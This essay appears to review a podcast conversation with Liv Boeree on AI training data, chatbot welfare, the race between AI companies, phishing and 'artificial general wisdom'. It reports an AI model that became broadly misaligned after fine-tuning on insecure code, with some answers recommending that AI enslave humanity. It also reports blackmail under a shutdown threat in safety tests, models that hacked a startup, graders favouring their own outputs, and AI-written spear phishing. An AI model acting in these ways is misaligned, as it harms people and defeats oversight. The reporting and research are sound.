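Bad text can also cause harm unrelated to its subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, extra training on computer code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. About 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the research, *人工知能* (2026). Some of these answers recommended that AI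 enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when the examples gave an innocent reason for the flawed code, such as a lesson on computer security, as Betley reported in *Emergent Misalignment*. The model was apparently learning something about the kind of character who would write such code, and an innocent reason for writing it changed what the model learned.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) complicates Boeree's "garbage in, then garbage out". The researchers trained small models on clean web text and added varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model with 10% of its text from 4chan initially scored 49.5, and the clean model scored 41.4. The researchers then applied mild steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxic language as it writes. The 4chan model's score fell to 16.3,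 while the clean model's fell only to 36.3. They think a model trained on more examples of abuse forms a clearer internal representation of it, which makes it easier to suppress. The benefit began to shrink when more than 10% of the text came from 4chan.

The study covers one kind of bad behaviour in models with about a billion parameters, but Tice and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect. Their model trained on extra documents about *misaligned* AI did worse than the ordinary model at first (51% against 45%), but better after further training. Boeree is right that training text shapes behaviour. It is less clear that removing the unpleasant parts helps, and adding good examples seems to work better.

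### Rebuilding Meaning

At the end of the episode, Boeree recommends a project that aims to add good examples. She says a group called Rebuilding Meaning wants to ask people for something meaningful that happened to them, store the stories anonymously, and train a language model on perhaps 100 million of them. Asked for an example, Docker describes meeting and talking to a brother-in-law, and predicts that most of the stories would involve other people.

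Joe Edelman and Ellie Hain had just launched the organisation when Jim Rutt interviewed them on 30 January for The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 080* (2023). Edelman had earlier co-founded what became the Center for Humane Technology. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 080*, Hain asked people in her talk for the most meaningful experiences of their life, their past year and their past week. Edelman described a working prototype in which a language model reads such a story and picks out its "sources of meaning", the things a person attends to that make an experience matter to them. Rutt doubted that a language model was suited to this, since it mostly reproduces what the crowd thinks. Edelman answered that the task was closer to translation, which language models do well. His prototype used an existing model to interpret people's accounts, whereas Boeree imagines a new model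 learning from such stories.

Boeree's version involves too little text. If each story has 100 words, 100 million stories contain 10 billion words, or about 13 billion tokens at the usual rate of roughly three words to four tokens. That is less than 0.1% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. It is also less than the 20 billion tokens in the 4chan study's smallest training run, so a model trained on the stories alone would be small and weak.

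As extra training for an existing model, though, 13 billion tokens is a lot. Kutasov and colleagues saw an improvement after only 14 million tokens of fiction, equivalent to about 100,000 of these stories. The content of the text mattered more than the amount in another experiment, where 3 million tokens of careful advice to people with ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which an AI resisted temptation.

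The stories might not contain the wisdom Boeree expects. She thinks they would have more of it than an internet forum or even a scientific paper, and hopes they could contribute to what she calls artificial general wisdom. But a story about a meaningful moment shows what someone cares about, which is different from judging well. People would also have to type their stories into a box on a website, which would cause the same loss of tone and context that she complains about elsewhere. The most useful stories might be those in which someone explains a hard choice and how it turned out.

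Edelman now co-leads the Meaning Alignment Institute, which, by Edelman's account, works to align markets, democracies and AI with what is important to people. Polyweb, a newsletter, reported that OpenAI gave the institute a grant to study "democratic fine-tuning", in which ordinary people help decide the values a model learns. This method still asks the public what matters to them, but it uses the answers to guide a model's further training and does not require replacing the internet as the model's source of text.

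### Attachment and courtesy

Docker finds language models strikingly human and asks whether treating them as human will be a problem. Boeree thinks it could be, because if people who love a chatbot withdraw from everyone else, too many people could end up living alone without real human contact.

Later research gives this worry some support. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT over four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use, or heavy use to loneliness.

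Boeree also worries about the opposite mistake, that people will treat chatbots badly. She gives three main, independent reasons for saying please and thank you to GPT-4.

Her first is that it might be able to feel. Nobody understands consciousness even in animals, she argues, and people may create billions of these systems, so even a tiny chance of suffering deserves some concern. If there is a 0.1% chance that a chatbot can suffer, and people have a billion conversations with it, the expected number of conversations with a being that can suffer is a million, although there is a 99.9% chance that the number is zero. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues similarly argued that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future and that companies should start assessing their systems for it. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to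 end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models can suffer.

It is hard to know what would count as evidence that a chatbot has feelings. It has learned from many descriptions of human feelings, so it could produce a convincing plea whether or not it felt anything. The Dallas experiment doesn't settle the question either, because a system can represent Texas without experiencing anything. And if GPT-4 could suffer, there is no particular reason to think that "please" would make a difference to it. Politeness takes very little effort, so the argument can justify it even if it is very unlikely to matter, but the argument supports research into AI welfare better than it supports good manners.

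Boeree's second reason applies even if chatbots feel nothing. She says that someone who gets used to abusing a humanlike machine is more likely to abuse people. This is plausible, but a correlation wouldn't be enough to show it, because cruel people may be cruel to both chatbots and people without either habit causing the other. A proper test would randomly assign some people to be rude to a chatbot and then observe how they treated others.

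Docker doubts that ordinary people would be cruel to the model, because it would "feel too inhuman". Boeree replies that some people have sadistic tendencies. Docker accepts that there will always be psychopaths but asks about normal people, and Boeree never really answers that. They could both be right. If one user in a thousand is cruel, almost everybody behaves decently, but a service with 100 million users still has 100,000 cruel ones. Those users would matter a great deal if the model could suffer, and much less if the main danger were to the habits of ordinary people.

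The third reason, that GPT-4 is "learning off the conversations that it has", is the weakest as she puts it. A chat does not itself change the model's parameters. A rude message can affect later replies in the same conversation, but the effect ends with that conversation. A company may save conversations and train a later model on some of them, as OpenAI does with ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but it can choose which ones to use and which replies to reward. One person's manners will make almost no difference. Conversations that people publish may matter more. Kevin Roose's exchange with Sydney added to the online writing about badly behaved AI, which is the kind of text that Tice and colleagues found can influence a model.

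Boeree says alignment work "trumps all", even at the risk of hurting an AI that might be sentient, and that people need to test these systems to find out where they go wrong. Safety testing and concern for an AI's welfare do conflict in practice. In the blackmail tests, researchers confronted a model with the threat of being shut down, which might be among the worse things to do to it if it could suffer. But the tests also exposed behaviour that gentler treatment would not have revealed, and Anthropic then reduced it.

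## The race between AI companies and the limits of intelligence

Boeree opposes letting a system like GPT-4 loose on the internet before people understand it. When Docker asks whether companies are releasing models early because they are in an arms race, she says this is "almost entirely the explanation". She has some sympathy for the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft, who have investors to satisfy and feel trapped in a game, although she thinks they chose to play it. But she also says that these leaders get the money, fame and adoration if things go well, while everybody else carries the risk. She calls this "arguably one of the most reprehensible things anyone could do".

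### The trap and the externality

Boeree makes the two charges together, but they concern different problems with different remedies. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs another year of safety work. Each can wait or release now. The table shows their payoffs, with company A's first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

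If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A therefore releases in either case. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by waiting. This is another example of Moloch, and the companies themselves would gain from a binding agreement to wait.

The table leaves out the effects on everyone else. Suppose each release also does 3 units of harm to the public, through fraud, accidents or the risk of something worse. This harm is an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. When both companies release, they gain 4 between them and the public loses 6. Now remove company B, so that A has no rival to make an agreement with, and suppose A would earn 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. A would still release, gaining 1 while the public loses 3.

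Liability would help, because if A had to pay the 3, releasing would earn it only 1, so it would wait. Liability could also end the trap in the two-company game. Releasing there always earns a company exactly 1 more than waiting, so any charge above 1 would make waiting the better choice. But a court can take only what a company owns, and only after the harm has happened. The worst outcome Boeree mentions is the end of all biological life, and no one would be left to bring a claim, so risks of that size need rules that apply before release.

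### The case for gradual release

Docker defends OpenAI on the grounds that it trains its models on human feedback, improves them gradually and learns from its mistakes. The best argument for this approach is that rare failures are hard to find in a laboratory. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it. In 100 million conversations with the public, it would happen about a thousand times. Releasing weak models early exposes such failures while they do little damage, and gives schools, banks and governments time to adjust. A company that worked in secret for five years and then released a very powerful model would give these institutions no warning.

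This is a good argument as long as people notice the failures and can still undo them. It does not excuse a company for skipping tests it could have run first, and the people who suffer those thousand failures bear part of the harm to the public. A staged release can keep much of the benefit. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that its capabilities could be assessed, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

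### OpenAI and DeepMind

Boeree says she is criticising OpenAI in particular and that DeepMind has impressed her so far. The contrast was easy to draw in March 2023 because DeepMind was not selling a chatbot. It also had less reason to hurry because its owner, Google, made plenty of money from search. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public six days after the recording, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory a month later.

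Google DeepMind has since scored lower than OpenAI in three editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Outside experts grade AI companies' safety practices for the index, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A+ is worth 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.10 and DeepMind 1.76 in the July edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), and 2.31 and 2.08 in the December edition. The scores for July 2026 were 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI got higher grades than DeepMind in three of the six areas, including existential safety (D+ against D), and the same grades in the other three.

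These grades are mediocre and differ only slightly, and the institute that commissions them campaigns on the issue. OpenAI has also failed very publicly. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, describes the July 2026 controversy over OpenAI models that went rogue and hacked the startup Hugging Face.

The companies' promises to pause are better evidence about the trap. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, interviewed Sabina Nong, who led evidence-gathering for the 2026 index. Nong said Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, but will now consider pausing only if its competitors also pause. OpenAI attached similar conditions to its pledge, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges.

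The table shows why. A company that promises to wait whatever its rival does risks a payoff of 1. A company that promises to wait if its rival does avoids that risk, and two companies that both made this promise and could check on each other could get 3 each. But the reviewers found that nobody was willing to move first, and nobody had defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

### Speaking openly about the race

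Boeree wishes the leaders of AI labs would talk openly about their situation, which she knows they are all aware of. The institute's pause letter gave them an occasion to do so. It called for a verifiable pause by all key actors, which addresses the trap, and for liability for harm caused by AI, which addresses the externality. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, including the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI and DeepMind did not sign, and no leading company announced a pause.

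Boeree made the same argument at a TED conference that October. She quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". As she told the physician Eric Topol in *Liv Boeree*, this reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning to be ruthless at poker. She thinks that attitude is fine in a game that everyone has chosen to join and that harms few outsiders, but alarming in someone building AGI. Her talk also described Anthropic's scaling policy as a step in the right direction. Anthropic later dropped the policy's promise to pause unilaterally.

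By 2026, many leaders were saying what Boeree had hoped to hear. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to start slowing down yet.

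In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants development to slow down. Under his proposals, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model (one of the most advanced), submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators almost as much access as employees have. The government could block a dangerous model. The law would also limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and would moderate the pace of the whole industry. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders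 are telling us plainly*, report that Amodei suggests 60 to 90.

Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety, which the essay calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the table, waiting would become the better choice if a reputation for caution attracted staff and customers worth more than one point. Amodei still wants a law, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

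David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs and smaller firms cannot. This is true of fixed costs in general, since a $10 million bill that is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue would ruin one with $10 million. A law can avoid much of this problem by covering only frontier models, as Amodei proposes, but it would then miss the smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

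Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems a better response to the danger of regulatory capture than having no rules. A rule that benefits a company may also protect the public, so the company's interest in it is a reason to have someone else write the rule.

Talking openly has achieved little so far. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject appeared on 12 September, VandeHei and Allen found a voluntary accord but no new laws. California had already passed a transparency law for frontier AI in 2025, the subject of the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington.

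### What is dangerous about text

Docker asks what could be dangerous about text that a person could have typed in Word. Boeree's first answer is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. She imagines extremely well-written messages, each based on text about its victim, sent on an enormous scale. A person could write any one of them, but if each took half an hour of research and writing, a thousand would take 500 hours. A program can do the same work for the price of the computing.

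In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested such messages on 101 people in four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12% of their recipients to click. Emails that human experts tailored to each recipient got 54%. An AI system that looked up its targets online and wrote the emails by itself also got 54%, and with some human help it got 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI may be somewhat better or worse than the experts, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 54%.

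Boeree connects this danger to Meta's language model LLaMA, which Akhil notes had leaked within days of its release. Docker explains that leaks are a problem because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on a laptop, even though training it costs millions of dollars. The phishing experiment used commercial models, so criminals do not need a leak to write good phishing emails. But a company can no longer stop them once its model has leaked, because Meta cannot take back a file from thousands of computers the way OpenAI can close a criminal's account.

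Boeree also worries that people who let a machine read and write for them will get worse at thinking, just as she has become worse at navigating cities since she began using Google Maps. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with almost a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints but not answers, and some with only their books and notes.

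The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores. These results support Boeree's worry about people who are still learning a skill. They do not show that adults lose skills they already have, as she thinks she has with navigation. The results for the hint-giving version also suggest that the effect depends largely on whether the tool leaves people some of the thinking to do.

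### The most important century

Docker then raises an argument by Holden Karnofsky, at the time co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, that this is probably the most important century. In the blog series *The Most Important Century* (2021), the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Technology could eventually lead to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and lasts for a very long time.
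2. AI that automates scientific research could bring that future much sooner than past progress suggests, since it could also help to build better AI.
3. Such AI will probably arrive this century. Karnofsky put the chance at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.
4. What people do around that time could determine the character of everything that follows, for example by making one group's values permanent.

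The argument depends heavily on the fourth step. Boeree concedes that every generation has probably felt its own century to be the most important, and adds that each may have been right because technology keeps advancing. By that reasoning, the next century should be more important still, unless this one settles something permanently. Boeree's own reason meets that condition without relying on a galactic civilisation. People are now developing technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered viruses and AI, and these could cause extinction, which would be permanent.

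She has "high confidence" that the trend will play out, for good or ill, within 40 years, and thinks it could take as few as five. She does not name a specific event, so nobody can score the forecast exactly. Forty years from the episode is 2063. Karnofsky, whose argument she was endorsing, gave only even odds by about that date, so she was more confident than he was.

March 2028, five years after the episode, no longer looks like an extreme guess. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI overtakes people at AI research during 2027. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement employees signed in July 2026, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research. Amodei said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential* that he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years.

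Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that how fast people and organisations adapt will set the pace of AI's effects, which they expect to take decades. If they are right, AI could outdo the experts by 2028 and still take much longer to change the world.

### Problems that may resist intelligence

Boeree hopes that AI could end poverty, disease and ageing. Docker asks whether there are problems that no amount of intelligence could solve, and suggests North Korea, whose government has nuclear weapons and a firm hold on power. In some games, intelligence clearly helps only up to a point. Noughts and crosses is a draw between competent players, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old. It also could not beat a Nash equilibrium strategy in two-player poker.

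Boeree replies that a superintelligence could find a way to stop the weapons from firing. A clever enough player may be able to change the game, so the ceiling in noughts and crosses does not settle the question. But she imagines a system that has already solved every other coordination problem on Earth, which assumes much of what Docker doubts. Disabling the weapons would also not be enough to free people, because somebody would still have to remove the government without getting large numbers of them killed. Boeree admits that her belief that everything has a solution is an intuition, with no coherent argument behind it.

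She is more cautious about ageing. She suggests that language may have been an easy case because it has low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning a short program could produce it. Ageing involves an enormous number of interactions between cells and proteins, so skill with language may not carry over. She says she has no opinion on whether it will.

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of difficulty. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet computers took decades to master the game. A long string of random digits has very high complexity but contains no problem to solve. Skill that began with language has also already transferred well beyond it. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. VandeHei and Allen report that by November 2026, unreleased Claude models had discovered a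 new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power.

Unlike much professional work, all of these problems have checkable answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 did very well on the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. They argue that the easier a task is to measure with a standard test, the less it tends to resemble professional work. If so, success in mathematics is weaker evidence about open-ended research.

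Ageing is a hard problem partly because treatments take so long to test. If a treatment needs two years of thought and eight years of trials, an AI that did the thinking instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight. More intelligence would then help only if it shortened the trials, perhaps by finding an early sign in the blood that a treatment works. Boeree may therefore be right that progress will be slower on ageing than on language, but the speed of feedback explains the difference better than complexity does.

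### Artificial general wisdom

Docker suspects that people imagine superintelligence as almost godlike. Boeree agrees that an ever higher IQ would probably not be enough. She wants people to build artificial general wisdom, meaning AI with good judgment about which goals to pursue and how to reach them. She defines intelligence as knowing how to win a game and wisdom as knowing which games to play. Her example of someone who lacks wisdom is a brilliant physicist who chooses the wrong career.

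Part of this is a skill a model could learn. The physicist has to predict which job will still be satisfying in ten years, and a developer could train a model on many people's choices and how they turned out. The feedback would be slow and would never show how the careers people turned down would have gone. Models may be unreliable judges even of things they can compare directly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that when grading summaries, GPT-4 and other models tended to score their own above others that people considered equally good.

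The rest is a choice of values. If the physicist knows for certain that one job offers more discoveries and the other more time with the children, further prediction can't determine which to take, because that depends on what the physicist cares about more. A model could help someone think this through, but a developer who trained it to give the "right" answer would be choosing the model's values.

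Boeree expects a very wise AI to leave humanity alone, since it could get its energy elsewhere and perhaps take "a bit of mercury". That conclusion holds only if the AI already cares about people. An AI could be excellent at choosing games that serve its own aims and still find that humans obstruct them, so the alignment problem remains.

Boeree later told Topol that even perfectly enlightened leaders of AI companies would face the same dilemma, because each would fear that a less careful rival would deploy its system first if they went slowly.
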